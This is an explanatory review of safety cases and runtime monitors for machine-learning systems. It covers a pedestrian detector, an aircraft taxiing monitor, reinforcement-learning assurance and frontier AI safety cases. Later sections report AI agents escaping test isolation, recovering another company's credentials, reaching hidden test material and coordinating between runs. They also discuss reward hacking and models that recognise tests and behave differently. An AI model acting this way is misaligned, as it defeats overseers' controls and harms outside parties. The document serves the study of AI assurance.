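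When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLO network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. The car does not brake for an anomaly, because this check is meant to prevent braking for objects such as traffic cones.

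The operating domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with plain shapes, about 185 GB of data in total. It used three of its eight human figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. The verification set therefore has only three different people in its 208,884 images: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

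Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification. Their main results were:

| Requirement | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-frame sequences contain two or more misses within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

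SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least ten images a second, and the slowest took 51.6 milliseconds.

SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, with or without the anomaly detector, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it does with the detector. The last requirement in the table allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss. SMIRK with the detector exceeds that limit, but Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% when they report the results. The network alone meets the 1% limit but has too many false positives.

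The anomaly detector also had an uneven effect. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, all of them less than 50 metres from the car. Of those misses, 2,546 were in images of the construction worker, the only man in the verification set. The detector presumably rejected him in these images because the development data included no construction workers. SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the detector has rejected. The car braked for him in all four whole-system tests in which he appeared, but the image results are still a reason to worry about road workers.

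For the whole-system tests, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that included every pair of values at least once. SMIRK braked as early as its design allowed in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second.

The car did not brake for a plain shape in any of 13 scenarios or 13 slightly altered versions of them. Even if these had been 26 independent random tests, they would support only the claim that the car brakes for plain shapes less than 11% of the time. Testing every pair of conditions finds faults efficiently but does not measure how often they occur.

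Borg and colleagues stress three lessons:

- A simulator provides little variety in what is not a pedestrian, because nothing appears unless someone has scripted it. The team set the network's confidence threshold to give 0.1% false positives on development data, in which the only other objects were cylinders. The rate was 0.42% on the internal test data, which had cones and spheres.
- People easily misread the results of object detection. If a box overlaps a real pedestrian too little, it counts as a false positive, even though braking would be correct. The team had to spend substantial time agreeing on what the terms meant.
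- The score that developers use to select a model contains a decision about trade-offs. YOLO's default score gives most of its weight to how tightly the boxes fit. The team replaced it with average precision at a single, lenient threshold for overlap, which was easier to explain.

SMIRK shows that a team can complete the method and that even a very narrow operating domain leads to a large safety case, but it can't show that such a detector would be safe on a road. The simulator supplied perfect labels and scenery that barely varied, and the team gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

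### What a monitor adds to the argument

Tests before release support a conditional claim: if conditions resemble those in the tests, failures will be rare. A claim about actual operation must also cover the times when they don't. The probability of harm is at most the sum of three probabilities:

- that the component fails in conditions like those tested;
- that conditions are different and no alarm sounds;
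- that conditions are different, the alarm sounds, and the response is unsafe.

Testing the component does not address unfamiliar conditions. A monitor lets the team argue that the system will detect these conditions and respond safely. Without one, the team would have to show that they hardly ever occur, which is very difficult on public roads.

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017 to develop this kind of argument. The programme's page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines "continual assurance" as assurance that engineers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate during operation as the system and its environment change. The definition covers systems that keep learning after deployment, which AMLAS mostly leaves out.

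### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

One of the programme's test problems was taxiing an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A neural network, usually known as TaxiNet, takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The system doesn't have the aircraft's true position during operation, so a monitor can't directly check whether the network is right.

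Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculated the probability that the aircraft was within two metres of the centreline. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. It combines the current image, the taxiing network's estimates, a check for unusual images, and its own earlier estimates of the aircraft's position. It also forecasts about two seconds ahead. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the system no longer treats the safety claim as true and can command the aircraft to slow down or stop. The researchers and their industrial partners chose 30% by judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the disruption of stopping too often.

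They tested the measure in a flight simulator, under conditions new to both the measure and the taxiing network. The first three rows below are for a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two for one trained in clear weather.

| Simulated conditions | Violations recognised: network's estimate | Violations recognised: confidence measure | Safe positions recognised: network's estimate | Safe positions recognised: confidence measure |
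|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

At 12:15 under cloud, the network almost never detected that the aircraft was too far from the centreline. The confidence measure nearly always did, but it also raised false alarms for one in five safe positions. At 11:45 in clear weather, it still missed a fifth of the violations. Using the measure is far better than relying on the network's own estimate, but a safety case would have to account for those misses.

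Asaadi and colleagues see such measures as one part of a dynamic assurance case, which engineers keep up to date while the system is in service. The measured values change during a mission, and the system can act on them immediately. The written argument is meant to convince people, so engineers would revise it between missions.

### Assuring the monitor

A monitor is another component that can fail, so it needs its own requirements and evidence. The team must show that the monitor detects enough of the dangerous cases early enough for the system to respond, and that its software is correct. Asaadi and colleagues left the correctness of their monitor's software to future work.

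The monitor should also not share the weaknesses of the component it checks. The confidence measure used different images from those used to train the taxiing network, but both sets came from the same simulated environments, so a gap in those environments could affect both the measure and the network.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023), first presented in 2019, describes an earlier monitor by the same researchers. It is a statistical model that predicts the taxiing network's error on each image and how uncertain that prediction is. In familiar conditions, 68% of actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected of a normal distribution. Uncertainty rose in fog and in the evening, as it should. But it was also high for about 350 images in familiar conditions,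 probably because the researchers had sampled those conditions too sparsely.

False alarms also matter, and how serious they are depends on how the system responds. A false alarm that stops a taxiing aircraft usually causes a delay. SMIRK does not brake when it detects an anomaly, so mistaking a real pedestrian for an anomaly can be fatal.

### What the DARPA programme left behind

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the first phase, which included 18 months of research and development. Boeing worked with Collins Aerospace, SGT (where Asaadi and colleagues worked) and the University of California, Berkeley to test monitors in simulation and on a small aircraft. When a monitor detected an obstacle on the runway, the aircraft steered around it. When something obscured the camera's view, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.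 The tests show that these responses can work on a real aircraft, but DARPA doesn't report the number of trials or the rate of missed or false alarms.

HRL Laboratories combined monitoring with formal verification on a military ground vehicle. Its researchers produced computer-checked safety proofs about a mathematical model, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from that model. The monitoring matters because the proofs apply to the vehicle only when it behaves like the model.

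Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said after the first phase that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The second phase was to cover more hazards and make the methods work at a larger scale. DARPA's programme page gives no end date or final evaluation, but it directs readers to a public portal for the tools. The first-phase tools include Berkeley's VerifAI, for designing and analysing systems that use machine learning, and Vanderbilt University's ALC, which supports work from data collection and training through to verification.

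## Applying the method to reinforcement learning and frontier AI models

The images that reach a stop-sign detector depend very little on its earlier answers, so a team can collect suitable images in advance. In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner's actions partly determine what it encounters next. Imrie, Stefanakos and three colleagues at the University of York adapted AMLAS for RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) and called the result AMLAS-RL.

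### Plans in place of data sets

An RL agent observes the current state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

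Because the policy influences which states occur, nobody can inspect the training data before training starts. Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL therefore produces three plans instead of three data sets. The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the developers record. The internal test plan and the verification plan replace the two test sets, and independent testers again keep the verification plan from the developers.

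The four data properties still apply, but to the source of the data. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating domain (completeness) and generate sensor readings like those of the deployed system (relevance). The training plan must make the agent explore widely and revisit states where necessary (balance). The reward function complicates this because it also steers exploration, but developers don't write it until stage 4. Imrie and colleagues leave that overlap between stages to future work.

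AMLAS-RL also changes the requirements, setting them on whole runs because a single steering command is rarely safe or unsafe in itself. A left turn near an obstacle, for example, may begin a detour or a collision. If the agent controls the entire vehicle, the requirements on its runs are the same as the requirements on the system. By contrast, Festor and colleagues judged each of the AI Clinician's dosing decisions separately.

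### A simulated delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small wheeled vehicle in a simulator. Each mission places the vehicle, its goal, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones at random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

The verification team ran 500 random missions, plus 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 missions to estimate how often the vehicle moved between simplified states, and a model-checking program calculated the overall probabilities from those estimates.

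| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random missions | Verifiers' 500 random missions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6 | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spends at most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Collides with a probability of at most 0.1 | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

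Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally complied but failed the first two requirements near the obstacle, and they advise returning to stage 3. The results for two of the three requirements are less clear than that.

The collision result on random missions is convincing. The vehicle collided 27 times in 500 missions, whereas a vehicle exactly at the limit would average 50. The evidence near the obstacle is weaker, because a vehicle at the limit would do as well about one time in eight.

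The tests don't show whether the vehicle reaches its goal often enough. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would match or beat the 60.8% result about one time in nine. The apparent failure near the obstacle is a shortfall of only six missions out of 250, which could also be chance. The more useful finding is that the vehicle ran out of energy in about a third of the random missions, since these ended with neither an arrival nor a collision. Successful missions in the developers' tests used only about 89 of the 250 energy units, which suggests the vehicle was getting stuck.

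The limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the team compared it with an average, so they didn't test the requirement as written. If half the missions spent no time in unsafe zones and half spent 31 timesteps there, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would violate the requirement. Near the obstacle, the average was above the limit, so some missions must have exceeded 20 timesteps.

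The article also shows the need to check formal properties against the requirements stated in words. It defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as an arrival, but the printed properties require state 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and state 3 with a probability of at most 0.1, so a vehicle would have to crash to comply. The printed reward function also subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would give the agent ten points. The results make sense only if the software used the intended properties and reward function.

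Even with a correct reward function, an agent can earn a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want, a problem called reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues suggest that the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load. They therefore want the log of erroneous behaviour in stage 6 to record sequences of states. If engineers find a dangerous action in the log, they might add a shield that replaces it with a predefined safe one.

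### A car that takes instructions

A vision-language-action model for driving takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and written explanations. Its passenger can create a hazard, for instance by telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, developed argument patterns for such models and applied them to SimLingo, which drives in a simulator. (Yu works at York University in Canada, not at the University of York.)

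One pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second claim is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues divide the claims among nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They also extend a standard automotive hazard analysis to include "safe events", the expected outcomes of following safe instructions.

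Established hazard analysis carries over fairly well here because, whatever the passenger says, the car can only move or stop. Engineers can work out what each movement would do in each situation. But they can't list every way of phrasing an instruction, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial language to future work and report no test results. Their procedure ends with a search of the system's documents for evidence to support each remaining goal. It has no step for a goal that lacks evidence, so a team that followed it literally could miss the most important gaps.

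### The inability argument

A general-purpose model can write software, give advice or operate a computer, so its possible effects are much harder to list than a car's movements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It says these safety cases could be used in both companies' self-regulation and government regulation.

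Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model can't cause a given harm, a control argument is that it could but safeguards prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but won't. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an example of a trustworthiness argument, in which developers train a model to be honest by having it take part in debates. The sketch identifies problems that researchers must solve before the argument would be compelling.

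Barrett and colleagues study an inability argument about cyberattacks, based on a template by Goemans and colleagues. The argument's top claim is that "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it, that the model would not significantly help attackers who use known methods, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

Developers can test the first claim by giving the model hacking tasks. They can't directly test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. In an illustrative version by Barrett and colleagues, the developer detects a new kind of attack within one day, revises the safety case within five days, and takes the model offline within one more day. A further claim is that a new kind of AI-enabled attack won't cause over $1 billion of damage in the seven days after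 its detection, because no new kind of attack ever has.

This part of the case shifts from the model's inability to the claim that the damage would be limited even if the model enabled a new attack. The historical evidence is also weak, because past attackers did not have the model. Taking the model offline would not stop malicious software that it had already helped someone write.

The claim about known methods is now less credible for the strongest models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their intended isolation during internal cybersecurity tests. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) reports that the models recovered credentials belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and compromised parts of both companies' infrastructure. A developer of such models would need a control argument, and the incident is evidence against the controls OpenAI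 had in place.

### How much confidence seven components can give

Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident one could be in the seven-day shutdown claim. That confidence depends on seven components: evidence for each of the three deadlines, an assumption behind each piece of evidence, and the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay.

If the components are independent, the confidence in the claim is the product of their probabilities. With illustrative values, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three pieces of evidence, the result was only 0.2. If all seven components had the same probability p, 95% confidence in the claim would require p to be about 99.3% (p⁷ = 0.95).

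A second method adds up the doubts. If each component has a doubt of 1 − p, the confidence in the claim is at least 1 − 7(1 − p), which again requires p to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues write that this bound also assumes independence, but it holds whether or not the doubts are independent. Correlated doubts could make the true confidence higher.

A full case is much larger than this fragment. If it had 100 components, each would need about 99.95%. That figure seems hard to justify for a company's promise to shut down a profitable model under pressure, one of the doubts Barrett and colleagues raise.

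The calculation doesn't show that frontier models are unsafe, or that narrower components would do better, since a full AMLAS case also has many more than seven parts. Stating a hidden assumption adds a component and lowers the result, so a more thorough case can score worse. Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantified confidence and only one had a positive view. The numbers are probably more useful for finding the weakest parts of a case than for deciding whether to release a model.

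### What developers publish

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Developers also commonly publish system cards, which are different documents that describe a model's risks and the measures against them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a model that can browse the web, run code and use data from other applications. OpenAI chose to treat the model as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, and activated the safeguards that its framework requires at that level. An argument that the model is safe in those fields must therefore rest on the safeguards rather than on the model's lack of capability.

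A system card can supply evidence for a safety case, but readers have to connect the evidence to a claim themselves. Feakins and colleagues describe the risk arguments in these documents as implicit. It is unclear whether any developer has published a complete safety case for a frontier model.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of the evidence. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators about as much access as their own staff have. A proposed US law would require independent verification, a provision OpenAI supports. Access would help evaluators find faults, but they would still need a stated argument to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

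### Comparing the tasks

| Task | ML component under AMLAS | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Define the job | One function in a described system | Many uses, often chosen by customers |
| Identify hazards | Safety engineers derive them from an analysis of the whole system | Developers must anticipate misuse and harmful autonomous behaviour |
| Specify the data | A team writes requirements and checks the data against them | Developers train on enormous collections, largely from the web |
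| Verify the model | Independent testers use data hidden from the developers | The model may have seen the tests, or may recognise them |
| Keep the case valid | The team controls when the model changes | A supplier may update a model on which other companies' products depend |

The difference in hazards also changes what a good test result means. A stop-sign detector is dangerous when it fails, so 299 random tests without a failure are reassuring. But a model that could help with a cyberattack is dangerous when it succeeds, and even a 1% success rate gives an attacker who can make 299 independent attempts a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also try prompts that the testers never considered, so a low average success rate is poor evidence that the model can't help them.

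The data requirements carry over only in part. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover many of their capabilities afterwards. Developers therefore can't write a data requirement for every capability, the way a team might require more images of signs in fog. They can still try to exclude dangerous material. Feakins and colleagues suggest changing the pre-training data to limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though they accept that there is too much data to remove all such material.

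Testing is harder still because, as Lee and colleagues note, many AI systems have no agreed correct answers to test against. Evaluators instead compare them with people or older systems that nobody ever certified. Showing that a new system is no worse than what came before supports a safety claim only if the earlier arrangement was safe enough.

A model may be able to find test data that were kept from its developers. In the OpenAI incident, according to Autio, some agents reached the public paper and code for the hacking tasks that OpenAI was using to test them. The test runs were supposed to be independent, but the agents also shared discoveries through an internal package manager, a service that supplies software, so any statistical claim that assumed independence would have been wrong.

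A model could also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Barrett and colleagues measure the weight of evidence E for a claim C partly by how much E raises the probability of C, calculated as log(P(C|E)/P(C)). If a model would pass a test whether or not the claim were true, then P(C|E) = P(C) and the weight is zero, however many times it passes.

### Carrying over the whole method

York researchers want frontier developers to adopt more of the safety practices already established in other industries. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues propose a single way to build a safety case for a whole system, whether it contains a narrow component or a frontier model. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The approach considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, connects the technical and social parts of the argument, and builds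 on existing safety practice.

Feakins and colleagues argue that the frontier AI literature has adopted safety cases but left out much of the work they require. In their view, developers too often argue that a model is safe because pre-release tests found no serious problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case for a frontier model should likewise cover decisions about training, deployment and monitoring until the developer retires the model.

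The argument is strong where the hazard depends on how people use and supervise the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes the related point that hazards can arise from interactions between components even when none has failed. A developer that tested only the model would miss such hazards. But the criticism doesn't apply equally to all frontier work. The debate sketch, for example, covers training and includes further training during deployment to keep the model honest.

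One objection by Feakins and colleagues is that the cyber template supports its claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. This flaw is real but can be fixed. Barrett and colleagues had already inserted an argument there, which made its weaknesses visible.

Feakins and colleagues also sketch a case of their own. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it addresses two hazardous events: the model helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, and the model only appearing to share its developers' aims. For each, they cite measures during development, deployment and later operation. Much of the evidence comes from published research on different models, so a real developer would have to show that the results hold for its own model. It would also have to justify considering only two hazardous events.

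Their treatment of extreme harm has a deeper problem. They observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of the risk infinite, and propose to handle this with the UK principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle lets a developer stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no cost is too high. The principle can guide a decision only after someone has put a finite value on the harm.

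### Where the system ends

Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, doubts in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that developers can apply the method to highly capable AI. Assurance begins with a system boundary, which separates what the designer is responsible for from the environment. If the boundary is too narrow, the case misses risks, and if it is too wide, the designer must answer for things nobody can control. The designer must also define an operating domain. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, which are also studied in agent foundations, a field concerned with the basic nature of agents.

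The OpenAI incident illustrates the boundary problem. Autio asks whether the agent was the model, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the group of copies that communicated. Each answer suggests a different remedy. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for frontier AI, recommends analysing subsystems separately and then the ways they might interact. That approach would be right here, but it only works if the developers know which interactions are possible. OpenAI's models created a connection between runs that the test's design treated as separate.

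Even so, OpenAI could have drawn a better boundary without a theory of agency. The package manager was OpenAI's own, and an assurance case covering the whole test environment should have included it. Singh argues that describing the agents as "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. On this evidence, the York researchers are right that whole-system analysis would help.

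Long's objection is more persuasive about operating domains. A developer can narrow the domain by restricting a model's users, tools and network access. But unlike a stop-sign detector, which has no control over conditions such as fog, a capable agent may find a way around the restrictions that define its domain. The claim that it will stay within them therefore needs its own evidence. Engineers can test whether an agent can escape by known routes, but they have no established way to show that a much more capable agent won't find another.
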